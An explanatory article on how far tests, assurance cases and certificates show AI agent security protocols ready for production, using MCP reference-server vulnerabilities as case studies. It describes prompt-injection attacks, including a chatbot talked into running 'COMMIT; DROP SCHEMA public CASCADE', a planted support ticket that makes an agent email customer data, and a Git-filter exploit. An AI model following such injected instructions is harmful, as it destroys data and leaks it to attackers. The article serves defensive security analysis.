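# Reference implementations of AI security protocols: what tests, audits and certificates show about readiness for production

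## Reference code, assurance and certification: the basic terms

An AI security protocol is a set of rules and checks meant to keep an AI system from acting on an attacker's behalf. Researchers and companies publish these protocols with code, which usually comes with automated tests. Somebody outside the project then has to decide whether to deploy the code.

Aigis is a free defence for AI agents. On its front page, the developers report that version 1.1.0 passes 1,434 tests, detects 144 of the 154 attacks in a benchmark, and raises no false alarms on 26 harmless inputs. They also list the kinds of attack behind the ten misses and do not claim to have solved them, which is more candid than many projects are. But even if the 26 harmless inputs were a random sample of ordinary traffic, zero alarms would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 11%. All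 1,434 tests could also pass on a defence that fails in use, depending on what kind of code the repository holds and what the tests exercise.

### Agents, attackers and protocols

An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, files or databases. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic released. A program called an MCP server makes the tools available, and the AI application connects to it.

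Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in data a model reads, so that the model follows them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the standard example of somebody emailing a person's AI assistant with instructions to forward all of that person's mail to a third party. The user regards the email only as data, but the model receives the email and the user's request as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

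Whether a defence works against this depends on the threat model, a statement of what the defence protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do. The mail assistant's defence, for example, might be meant to protect the contents of the mailbox from a stranger who can send any email but cannot log in to the account or alter the software. A security protocol, in the strict sense, is a specified set of messages, checks and rules meant to maintain a stated security property against a stated attacker, and it cannot be tested unless both are stated.

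A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's protocol specifications, shows what such a protocol looks like. It wraps MCP messages in a security layer called MCPS, with four parts:

- cryptographic "passports" that identify agents;
- a signature on every message;
- signatures on the definitions of tools, so that a client can detect tampering;
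- protection against replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again.

### What kind of code a repository holds

*Reference Implementation*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as an implementation that serves as a definitive interpretation of a standard's requirements. Such an implementation can show that the standard can be built, and it gives other developers something to test their own versions against. NIST adds that it "may or may not have the quality of a commercial product".

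Engineers use "reference implementation" in two senses, as Joel Halpern noted in the mailing-list thread *What a reference implementation is* (2023). It can mean the best-known implementation or the one whose behaviour defines the system. He recalled that when the code for OpenFlow, a protocol for controlling network switches, conflicted with the written specification, the code was taken as correct. The IETF follows the specification instead. This matters for security because, where the code defines the system, a vulnerability in it counts as correct behaviour until somebody changes the definition.

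Neither sense implies that the code is fit for live use. Verifiable-Agent-Trust-Envelope's *Security Policy* calls its agent trust protocol code a "non-production reference demo" and disclaims, among other things, hardened key management. Secondary sources can omit such warnings. AgentWiki's *MCP Servers* says the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) reference servers provide "production-ready integrations", but the MCP maintainers warn in the repository that the servers are educational examples and not production-ready.

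A scaffold is skeleton code. Its structure is in place, but some parts may be stubs that others have to complete. Suppose a permission gateway contains a function `is_authorised(call)` whose whole body is `return True`. The program runs and passes every test that checks whether a legitimate call goes through. Only a test that sends a forbidden call would expose the stub.

A research artifact is code that researchers release so that others can reproduce a paper's results. One example is the repository for *Prompt Injection Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), which contains the agent configurations, the system prompts and the scripts that regenerate every figure and table. The researchers share the 301 attack prompts only with academics who ask. Google's code for CaMeL, the defence that Willison discusses, is another example. A successful rerun confirms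 that the paper reported its experiment accurately, but it does not show whether the defence would work for an organisation with different tools, users and attackers.

### Specification, implementation, deployment

The specification is the text that defines what the protocol does. An implementation is code written to follow that text. A deployed system is that code running on particular machines, with particular settings, alongside other software. A flaw can enter at each step. MCPS is a convenient example because the steps are easy to see.

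A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. If an honest mail server delivers an email that contains an injected instruction, the signature on that delivery is valid. None of the four parts of MCPS inspects the content, so even a flawless implementation of the specification would let the attack through. This is not a defect if the threat model covers only tampering and impersonation, but a reader who assumes that "secure MCP" covers prompt injection will be wrong. CyberSecAI's *SMCP* (2026), another draft security layer, alleges that the specification of MCP itself has a "fundamental absence of identity, authenticity, and trust semantics". The company is promoting its own remedy, so the allegation needs checking. If it is right, careful programming of an MCP server will not close the gap.

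The same term can mean different things in a protocol's specification and in the software that implements it. Sharif's draft defines trust levels from L0 to L4, and L4 requires full mutual authentication and a check that the credentials have not been revoked. The README of *MCPS*, a software package for the protocol, places the revocation check at L2 and uses L4 for agents that have passed a security scan and a manual audit. The two documents may describe different versions. Either way, the statement "this agent is at L4" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which document it refers to.

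A deployment can be insecure even when the specification and code are sound. The package has a setting for the lowest trust level that a server accepts. If an operator sets it to L0, the level at which agents present no credentials, the specification and code give the operator no protection. Tests in the repository cannot catch this because the setting is on the operator's machine.

### Assurance as claim, argument and evidence

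Assurance is justified confidence, resting on evidence, that a system has the security properties claimed for it. Safety engineers long ago developed a way of laying out the justification, the assurance case. Rhodes, Boland and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, describe its three elements:

- A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false.
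- Evidence is information that supports a claim, such as test results or a formal analysis.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and under what assumptions.

Building the case means stating the top claim, breaking it into sub-claims until each is small enough to check directly against evidence, writing down the assumptions, and then judging whether the whole case is strong enough. Rhodes and colleagues illustrate this with a cash machine that must not allow unauthorised access to a bank account. An agent gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and controls which calls go through, needs a similar tree of claims.

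The top claim is that this gateway blocks tool calls the user has not authorised. The assumed attacker can write any text the agent reads but has no access to the gateway's machine or the user's account.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every tool call passes through the gateway | Network settings; attempts to reach each tool directly | One tool has a second address that skips the gateway |
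| 2. The gateway lets a call through only if its policy permits the call | Unit tests, code review, a proof | Two spellings of one file path get different answers |
| 3. The policy permits only what the user authorised | Comparison of policies with users' actual requests | The policy allows email to any address because one task needed it |
| 4. The attacker cannot change the policy | Attack testing; a review of who can write to it | A language model drafts the policy after reading the attacker's text |

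To join the rows into one argument, let $E$ be the set of calls that the tools execute, $P$ the set that the policy in force permits, and $A$ the set that the user authorised. The top claim is that the user authorised every call the tools execute, or $E \subseteq A$. Sub-claims 1 and 2 together give $E \subseteq P$, and sub-claims 3 and 4 give $P \subseteq A$. These two inclusions imply the top claim. If either is false, the argument no longer supports the top claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, the policy might permit an unauthorised call that the agent never happens to make.

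Unit tests, which check that one piece of code gives the expected result on chosen inputs, belong in row 2. Adding more of them would strengthen that row but not the other three. In the mail example, the policy may allow email to any address. The gateway then behaves as the tests require when it checks the call "send this to the attacker" against that policy and lets it through.

The division between rows also shows where a design that looks like ordinary code uses a language model. One example is Progent, a permission layer for agents. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), its check on each call is deterministic, but a language model writes the policy. Evidence about the check therefore does not apply to the policy.

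A gateway that blocks every call makes $E$ empty, and the empty set is a subset of $A$, so the top claim is true even though the product is useless. Showing that a gateway also lets work proceed requires a separate claim with its own evidence.

Proponents of assurance cases acknowledge that the method has limits. Rhodes and colleagues list how much evidence is enough among the open problems. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC 15026, does not answer this either. According to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard requires claims, argument, evidence and assumptions to be present but sets no requirement on their quality. A case can therefore contain every required part and still be weak throughout. It can also contain claims that are true but irrelevant. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from the firm that developed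 the notation, gives "Unit testing is complete" as a sample claim. Even if true, this claim concerns the developers' work and does not show whether the gateway blocks anything.

For this reason, newer versions of the method require more than supporting evidence. In the version that Rushby (2024) summarises, a step in the argument usually includes a side-claim stating the conditions under which the sub-claims suffice. The case also records defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. The right-hand column of the table lists defeaters. A case deserves more confidence when its developers have looked for defeaters and answered them than when they have only gathered supporting evidence.

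### Declaration, assessment and certification

Who makes the case matters as well as what it contains. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. A first-party assessment is done by the provider, a second-party assessment by a customer or prospective user, and a third-party assessment by an assessor that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant's assessment still counts as first-party if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.

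Not every assessment ends in a formal statement. A security audit, for instance, may produce only a list of findings. When someone formally states that a product has met specified requirements, ISO/IEC calls the statement a declaration if it comes from the first party and a certification if it comes from a third party. Both can rest on the same list of claims. For example, under the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), a vendor may assess itself or go to an approved test facility.

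Companies do not always keep to this vocabulary. Accenture's *Functionality Certification* grades agents that run on the company's own platform against the company's own tests. An agent passes the security part if more than 80% of harmless prompts get through and the guardrails block more than 80% of malicious ones, so it can earn the label while nearly a fifth of the malicious prompts succeed. For documentation, the assessors currently check only that a README exists. Accenture publishes these criteria, and readers need them to judge what the label is worth.

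"Production certification" has a definite meaning only when the issuer, criteria, object, version and date are named. An example of a usable statement is "On 3 March 2026, laboratory L certified that release 2.3.1 of gateway G, in the configuration given in the annex, met the 2025 edition of standard S." Anyone can then check whether S covers prompt injection.

Established practice requires nearly the same list. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires a certificate to identify the certification body, the client, the date, the scope, and any expiry date, according to the clause-by-clause reproduction by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). *Scope of certification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), repeats the standard's definition of scope: the product, the certification scheme, and the standards the product meets, with their dates of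 publication. The definition does not mention a version number, but a software product's name alone identifies very little. The Aigis developers add new detectors every week, so a certificate for version 1.1.0 would soon no longer describe what a new user downloads.

It is important to check who issued a certificate, because it can name a familiar organization that did not issue it. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so "ISO-certified" does not identify the certifier. A genuine certificate is also not a warranty, since ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

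### What a language model changes

All of this applies to any security software, but when the system includes a language model, the evidence is harder to gather and becomes outdated sooner.

Conventional code mostly gives the same output for the same input, so a test that passes today will usually pass tomorrow. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Higher values of $T$, the temperature, make lower-scoring tokens more likely. *Prompt Injection Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* reports $T = 0.7$, at which repeated runs can differ, so one passing run is only one sample. If an injected instruction succeeds on 1% of attempts, a single test has a 99% chance of passing, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts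 has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, of succeeding at least once. To rule out a 1% success rate for that one attack at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 runs in which the attack fails every time.

Attackers also write in ordinary language. A program that builds database queries can neutralise the special characters an attacker would use to insert a command, because database commands have a recognisable form. But a sentence such as "Please forward the March invoices to our new accountant" has the same form whether the user or a thief wrote it. No list of malicious sentences is complete, and an attacker can write one that a benchmark of 154 attacks does not include.

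Finally, the model may change while the code stays the same. Some defences run on a model whose files the operator keeps, so the operator decides when to replace it. Others call a model hosted by a company, which can update or withdraw it without any change to the repository's code, tests or version number. A certificate for such a system has to name the model and its version as part of what is certified. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to consider changes that affect a certificate, but they can act only on changes that someone has noticed.

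## What unit tests on reference code show, and what they miss

In the assurance case for an agent gateway, unit tests support the sub-claim that the gateway allows only the calls its policy permits. The strength of this evidence depends on the inputs the developers choose. Flaws in three servers from the official MCP repository show how much reasonable-looking inputs can leave out.

### Test inputs and coverage

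Suppose a gateway should restrict an agent to the files in one directory, and a developer writes this check:

```python
def allowed(path, root):
    if path.startswith(root):
        return True
    return False
```

With `/srv/repo` as the root, one unit test checks that the function returns `True` for `/srv/repo/notes.txt`, and another checks that it returns `False` for `/etc/passwd`. Both pass, which shows that this version of the code gives the right answer for those two paths. Any conclusion about other paths assumes that the code handles them the same way.

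Developers often report coverage as a sign that their tests are thorough. Line coverage is the share of lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur, so an `if` is fully covered only when the tests make its condition both true and false. Suppose a server sets an agent's trust level to L0 if the agent hasn't stated one, and then looks up the permissions for that level. A single test with no stated level runs every line but produces only one of the two outcomes of the `if`, so line coverage is 100% and branch coverage is 50%.

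The two tests of `allowed` reach 100% on both measures, but the function is still insecure. It returns `True` for `/srv/repo/../../etc/passwd`, which the operating system resolves to `/etc/passwd`. It also returns `True` for `/srv/repo-private/key`, which is in a different directory whose name starts with the same characters. Coverage measures which code ran, not how varied the inputs were. A missing check doesn't lower the figure either, because it has no lines to count.

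Omissions like these tend to go undetected when the same person writes the code and its tests. A developer who did not think of `..` while writing the function will probably not think of it while choosing test inputs. The tests then pass because they share the code's mistaken assumption. More tests by the same developer mostly add kinds of input the code already handles.

### How a scaffold passes

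A stub that approves everything, like the `is_authorised` function in the permission gateway, can also score well on coverage. Here is one that should verify the signature on a message:

```python
def verify(message, signature, key):
    return True  # TODO: check the signature
```

Suppose the test suite contains 200 tests, each of which signs a message with the correct key and confirms that `verify` accepts it. All 200 pass. Line coverage of the function is 100% because its only line runs, and it has no branches for the tests to miss. A real implementation, with separate branches for malformed keys and truncated signatures, could easily have lower coverage than the stub.

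The stub would fail a test that signs a message, changes one character, and checks that `verify` rejects the result. This is a negative test, which checks that code rejects what it should. Security code needs many negative tests because security properties are usually about what must never happen. To judge how much a passing suite shows, a reader can start by counting its negative tests.

### Searching beyond hand-picked inputs

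A negative test still covers only one input. Suppose the developer replaces the stub with code that checks only the first 64 bytes of each message. The test with one altered character passes if the message is short, but an attacker can alter anything after byte 64 of a longer message without being detected.

In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs in search of a counterexample. For signatures, part of the rule is that a signature on one message must not validate a different one:

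$$\text{for all } m' \neq m:\quad \text{verify}(m', \text{sign}(m, k), k) = \text{false}$$

The program might try several hundred pairs of messages and, if a pair breaks the rule, reduce it to the shortest pair that still breaks it. But if the generator produces only messages under 64 bytes, the program will miss the flaw. The developer still chooses the generator and can build a wrong assumption into it.

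Fuzzing runs code on a very large number of inputs, often made by randomly altering valid ones, and checks for crashes, hangs and similar faults. Many fuzzers also record which branches each input reaches, and keep altering those that reach new code. The method works well on code that parses complicated formats. But a signature check that wrongly returns `True` does not crash, so a fuzzer will not detect the error unless the developer supplies a way to recognise the wrong answer.

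Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults in code. A tool makes a small deliberate change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or making a function always return `True`, and reruns the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding any that behave the same as the original. The mutant that always returns `True` is in effect the stub again, so it survives the 200 tests with valid signatures. Mutation testing cannot reveal that a check is missing, because the tool only alters existing code.

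### Replacing the model with a test double

A test double is a simple stand-in for a component that is slow, expensive or unpredictable. In agent software that component is often the language model. The double might always reply with the tool call "read `notes.txt`", so the test is fast and gives the same result every time.

A test that replaces the model with a scripted double cannot show how a real model behaves, such as whether it follows an instruction hidden in a file, what arguments it writes for a tool, or how much its replies vary between runs. For some defences this does not matter. If a gateway must block a forbidden call whatever the model produces, a double scripted to produce that call is a better test than a real model, which might not produce it.

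Other defences work by influencing the model, so a unit test that replaces the model with a double cannot show whether they stop attacks. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, propose adding security guidance to the tool descriptions that the model reads, and making the model review its intended calls before they run. They report that attacks succeeded 0.13% of the time on a benchmark of 792 malicious prompts. A unit test with a double could confirm that the guidance appears in the description, but it could not support the 0.13% figure, which depends on how real models respond to the guidance.

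### The Postgres server

The Postgres MCP server was one of Anthropic's reference servers. It lets an agent inspect and query a PostgreSQL database. Its access is meant to be read-only, so that an agent can answer questions about customer transactions, for example, without being able to alter them. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how an attacker could bypass that restriction.

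When the agent calls the query tool, the server does the following:

1. It reads the SQL query, a string of text, from the tool call.
2. It takes a database connection from a shared pool.
3. It sends `BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY`. PostgreSQL will now reject any command that writes, until the transaction ends.
4. It sends the query exactly as it arrived.
5. It returns the resulting rows to the agent.
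6. Whether or not the query succeeded, it sends `ROLLBACK` to end the transaction and puts the connection back in the pool.

The outcome depends on the query:

| | `SELECT 1` | `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE` | `COMMIT; DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server opens the read-only transaction | Transaction open | Transaction open | Transaction open |
| Server sends the query | Database returns 1 | Database rejects the command | `COMMIT` ends the transaction, then `DROP SCHEMA` deletes every table |
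| Server sends `ROLLBACK` | Transaction ends | Transaction ends | Database warns that no transaction is in progress |
| Tables afterwards | Intact | Intact | Gone |

A developer might well use the first two queries as tests, and both would pass. `SELECT 1` checks that reading works, and `DROP SCHEMA` on its own is a proper negative test of the server's main security claim. These two checks are examples, not the project's actual test suite.

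The attack in the last column works because the server's database library accepts several semicolon-separated statements in one string. The guard and both tests are written for queries that contain a single statement. The attacker needs no access to the database. In Datadog Security Labs' example, an end user tells a chatbot that a migration is under way and asks it to run the query "as is".

Several of the stronger methods could also miss this flaw. A mutation tool might delete the line that opens the read-only transaction. A `DROP SCHEMA` sent on its own would then succeed, its test would fail, and the mutant would count as killed, which suggests that the tests cover the guard well. If the developer had replaced the database with a test double that only records commands, even the malicious query would look correct, because the record would show the opening command, the query and the `ROLLBACK`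 in the right order. A conformance test would not catch the flaw either, because the server does accept a query and return a result, as MCP requires.

A property-based test could find the flaw by checking that the database is the same after every call as before it, but only if the generator produces queries with more than one statement. Suppose it joins two statements, each picked at random from twenty kinds, of which two end a transaction and five write to the database. On average, one pair in forty ends the transaction and then writes. The chance that 200 pairs include at least one such pair is $1 - (39/40)^{200}$, or about 99%. But a developer who builds such a generator has already stopped assuming that a query is one statement, and could write the negative test directly.

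Datadog Security Labs recommends connecting the server to the database through an account with restricted privileges. This would stop the deletion even after the transaction ends, but it would not stop a related attack, in which an attacker sends `COMMIT` followed by a command that sets the connection's time limit to one millisecond. The connection returns to the pool with that setting, and any query on it that takes longer fails, including other users' queries, until the server replaces the connection. A test that makes one call on a fresh connection cannot detect this, because the damage appears only in the next call.

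The fix takes a few lines. The server now sends the query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one statement, so PostgreSQL rejects `COMMIT; DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE`. The server also closes the connection after each call, so a changed setting cannot carry over to the next one. The fix does not limit what an agent can read, so the operator still needs to restrict that with database permissions.

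The fix was slow to arrive, and most users never got it:

- **19 November 2024:** Anthropic released the first version, with the flaw in it.
- **27 November 2024:** A security researcher reported the flaw through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports.
- **1 April 2025:** A Datadog engineer, unaware of that report, submitted another one together with a patch.
- **9 April 2025:** The engineer sent the patch to Zed Industries, a company that maintained its own copy of the server. Zed released a fixed version the same day.
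- **29 May 2025:** Anthropic fixed the code in its repository, six months after the first report, and archived the server.

When the case study was published in August 2025, Anthropic had not released the fixed code as a package. People who installed the server from npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript packages, still received the vulnerable version 0.6.2. Even after Anthropic had deprecated it, Datadog Security Labs counted 21,000 npm downloads and 1,000 Docker image downloads a week. Every download contained the flaw, but automated systems account for some of them, so these figures don't measure the number of users.

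### The SQLite server

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an older kind of flaw in the SQLite reference server, SQL injection, in which text that should be data becomes part of a database command. The server did not use the standard remedy, a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately.

Trend Micro illustrates the danger with a hypothetical support system. A customer submits a ticket through a web form whose text ends the database command early and adds a second ticket. The second ticket is marked "open" and contains instructions for an AI support agent. The system checks "pending" tickets for prompt injection but not open ones, so when the agent later reads the planted ticket, it follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

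When software builds a command by joining strings, a unit test that saves a ticket reading "My printer is broken" would pass. A ticket reading "I can't log in" will often break the command, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text too early. A test with that ordinary complaint could have revealed the problem, even if the person writing it knew nothing about attacks.

Fixes need tests too. Trend Micro suggests a quick patch that passes data separately and rejects any query containing a semicolon. The patch blocks a second statement, but it also blocks `SELECT 1;`, and many people end queries with a semicolon out of habit. Only a positive test, which confirms that legitimate queries still work, would reveal this.

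Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025, thirteen days after Anthropic archived the server. Anthropic replied that the report was out of scope because the code was an archived demonstration, and it did not plan a patch.

Trend Micro reported that developers had forked the SQLite server, or copied it on GitHub, more than 5,000 times, but this figure counts forks of the entire repository, which held about twenty servers. Many developers also fork a repository only to read it or propose a change. It is unknown how many of the forks run the SQLite server, or how many of those receive text from strangers. The figure therefore does not support Trend Micro's claim that the unpatched code "now exists inside thousands of downstream agents".

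Trend Micro also states that Anthropic has archived all of its reference implementations, but in April 2026 the README of the Model Context Protocol repository listed seven servers that were still maintained, including the Git server. It listed thirteen others as archived, including Postgres and SQLite.

### The Git server

Git is the system most programmers use to track changes to code, and the Git MCP server lets an agent use it. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, reports three vulnerabilities in the server. A Cyata researcher began to find them simply by reading the code. An attacker could exploit all three through prompt injection, for example by placing instructions in a README that the agent reads. Each has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

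**A limit that the server did not enforce.** An operator could start the server with `--repository` to confine it to one repository. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records that the server never compared this setting with the path in each tool call, so an agent could work on any repository the server could reach. A test that configures repository A and then asks about A would pass. Coverage could still be 100%, because the missing comparison had no lines to cover. The fix resolves both paths, including symbolic links, before comparing them. The function `allowed` above would need the same step.

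The server's `git_diff` tool passed its `target` argument to the Git command line unchecked. A test that used a branch name as the target would pass. But Git treats a target of `--output=/home/user/.bashrc` as an option and overwrites that file with the diff, which is usually empty. *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, adds that `git_checkout` had the same fault. The corrected server rejects arguments that begin with a hyphen and checks that the rest refer to something in the repository.

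The `git_init` tool could turn any directory into a repository. An attacker could use it on the directory that holds a user's login keys, then use the other Git tools to read the keys into the model's context. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the maintainers removed the tool because the server was meant to work only on existing repositories.

Cyata also found a way to run code of the attacker's choice, but it requires a second tool that can write files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem server or a code editor's built-in file tool. The team first considered Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at certain moments, but these need a permission that the file-writing tools do not set. Git filters do not need it, because Git runs them as shell commands. The attack creates a repository with `git_init`, uses the file tool to write a configuration with a malicious filter, and then calls `git_add`,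 which makes Git run the filter. Neither server has to malfunction in the last two steps, so unit tests of each server alone would not reveal the combination.

Cyata sent its first report, about the unchecked paths, on 24 June 2025. The next day it was marked "informative", a label for reports that call for no immediate action. Cyata kept looking for more serious effects and sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September, and committed a fix on 17 December. Version 2025.9.25 had already removed the `git_init` tool.

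The public records differ on fixed versions and severity. The CVE texts list 2025.12.17 as the fixed version for the other two flaws, while Cyata and GitLab's advisory database list 2025.12.18, so 2025.12.18 is the safer choice. INCIBE rates the argument flaw 6.3 ("medium") under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system, while GitLab rates it 7.1 ("high") under version 3.1.

### How far flawed code has spread

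If few people copy reference code, its flaws matter mainly to those who install it directly. Several studies from 2026 measure either copying or flaws across many MCP servers, but none traces the Postgres, SQLite or Git flaws from the reference repository into other projects.

Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, collected 7,508 MCP repositories and compared code from different developers on two measures of similarity: shared vocabulary and long stretches of matching code. They inspected 20 of the most similar pairs on each measure, ignoring overlap that came only from standard boilerplate. They found real copying in 12 of the 20 pairs selected by shared vocabulary and 17 of the 20 selected by matching stretches.

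Kim and colleagues call copying "pervasive", but the 60% and 85% apply only to the most similar pairs, which on the vocabulary measure were 758 out of about 29 million. The number of repositories with a close match is a better indication of scale. On the same measure, 764 of 8,861 repositories, or about 9%, had at least one, before allowing for matches that are not real copies. The 8,861 includes the study's collection of agent skills. The largest group of linked repositories had 38 members. Copying of whole servers is therefore common enough to carry a flaw into dozens of projects, but most servers in the study are not near-copies of another. Copying a single vulnerable function would barely affect either measure.

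Copying appears to be much more common among agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that 67% of 137,470 skills had at least one close relative. Starting from 938 skills containing code relevant to security, they found 6,376 related skills, of which 2,676 contained the same pattern. Such code is not necessarily vulnerable, and skills are easier to copy than servers because most consist of a single text file. Still, applying the same method to MCP servers could help investigators use a known flaw to find others.

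TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 MCP servers, gives more direct evidence of inherited flaws. Repositories with no commits of their own had the highest average number of security issues. TrendAI believes most of these are forks and mirrors that inherited their issues from the original. That is plausible, but TrendAI does not name the originals, so it is unclear how many of the issues came from reference servers. Neither a server's popularity nor a "verified" badge from a directory made much difference.

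Counts of flaws also depend heavily on the scanner. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned 14,353 servers, checked a sample of 294 findings by hand, and found that only 56% were real. For command injection, the class closest to the Git server's argument flaw, only 7 of 42 findings were real, so an unchecked count of such flaws could be about six times too high. Kraishan also found that the official MCP registry stores no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records, so its data cannot show where a copied tool reappears or whether anyone has repaired it.

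Similar flaws can also arise without copying. Shi and colleagues examined 53 confirmed vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and found that 81% followed one pattern, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation such as a database command. The three reference servers fit that pattern, but so do many past web vulnerabilities, and many developers will have made the mistake on their own.

In one of the cases, a weakness did spread through borrowed code. The Markdownify server would fetch any web address, including private ones that an outsider could not reach. The maintainer added a check to block private addresses, but a user then pointed out that the check came from another project and had the same known bypasses.

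### Who is responsible for copied reference code

The argument for holding adopters responsible is based on the warning at the top of the repository's README, where the maintainers describe the servers as "educational examples for developers building their own MCP servers, not as production-ready solutions" and tell developers to add safeguards that suit their own threat model. The repository's security policy also states that the repository is "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". Model Context Protocol's documentation offers the archived servers "for historical reference only", and the archive's README, which Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces, has a notice that begins "NO SECURITY GUARANTEES". Even Trend Micro concedes that Anthropic clearly advertised the SQLite server as unfit for production.

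Another argument on this side is practical: short examples are easier to learn from, and code that handles every attack is long. If publishing an example created a duty to maintain it like a product, developers would publish fewer of them. Anthropic's decision to archive thirteen servers could count as the responsible choice for code it did not intend to maintain.

But the warning was less clear in practice than it is in the current README. The opening of a Model Context Protocol README from December 2024, a month after the Postgres server's release, has no warning about production use. It says the servers give models "secure, controlled access to tools and data sources", a phrase that the current README keeps just below the warning. In April 2026 the README's setup example still installed the archived Postgres package, whose flaw Datadog Security Labs had reported a year earlier.

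The maintainers also did not always follow the policy. Another copy of it, also undated, invites vulnerability reports through HackerOne. Anthropic accepted Cyata's report, and GitLab's entry for one of the resulting CVEs links to an advisory in the same repository that was supposed to take no reports. This was better for users, but it left researchers with no reliable way to know whether a report would be accepted.

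Critics argue that people treat reference code as a model of good practice whatever its label. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) describes the Git server as a demonstration of how developers should safely expose repositories to agents. If that is its purpose, a security flaw makes it a bad example as well as a bad product. CloudTweaks' *MCP Security* (2026) quotes Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, making the same argument that if Anthropic gets security wrong in its own model of "what good should look like", anyone can. Cyata sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from that conclusion. Stanley's *MCP security isn’t inevitable* argues more broadly that shared implementations and habits turn individual mistakes into a risk for many organisations at once.

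The copying studies partly support this argument, since they show that developers copy MCP code but not that they copied these flaws. The argument is strongest where the maintainers made a specific promise. The README describes the Postgres server as offering "read-only database access". A developer who has read the general warning might expect poor logging or no protection against overload, but still reasonably believe that the server cannot delete tables. The `--repository` setting was a similar promise.

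Maintainers can keep such promises without making the code production quality. For each security property they state, they could include at least one negative test by someone who did not write the code and is trying to break the property. For the Git server's `--repository` setting, a test with a single request for a different repository would have been enough. The Postgres flaw was harder to foresee, but an outside researcher reported it within eight days of release, and a test based on that report would have warned anyone who later copied the code and its tests.

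The dispute has since extended to the official software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own MCP servers and clients. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* alleges that the way MCP starts local servers lets attackers run commands, and that Anthropic and other vendors passed the risk to adopters by calling this behaviour "by design". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* notes that each project has to filter its own inputs until the code changes at its source. Whether or not the allegation is correct, the warning about educational examples does not answer it, because developers install the SDKs to build working products. The security policy also excludes reports about the example servers but explicitly invites reports about the SDKs.

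## Conformance tests: checking an implementation against the specification

MCP has official SDKs in ten programming languages, and a client built with the Python SDK has to work with a server built with the Go SDK. Each team's unit tests cannot show that it does, because each team writes them from its own reading of the specification. A conformance test checks any implementation, in any language, against the specification's requirements.

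### From a "must" to an executable check

Specifications usually mark their requirements with capitalised words. MUST and MUST NOT are absolute, SHOULD allows exceptions for a good reason, and MAY leaves the choice to the developer. To build a conformance suite, the test authors go through the text, extract each requirement and write a check for it. Suppose a specification says that a server MUST reject an expired access token. The check could run as follows:

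1. Connect to the server as a client.
2. Send a request with a valid token and confirm that the server answers it.
3. Send the same request with a token that expired an hour ago.
4. Record a pass if the server refuses the second request, and a failure otherwise.

Without step 2, a server that refuses everything would pass. The steps don't depend on how the server works inside, because the check covers only messages.

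The official suite, described in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, tests servers in this way. To test a client, it starts its own server, launches the client with that server's address and records what the client sends. Because the suite controls the server, it can also make the server misbehave. Carleton (2026), in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, says the suite's uses include simulating attacks and checking OAuth, the standard way for a user to grant a program limited access to an account.

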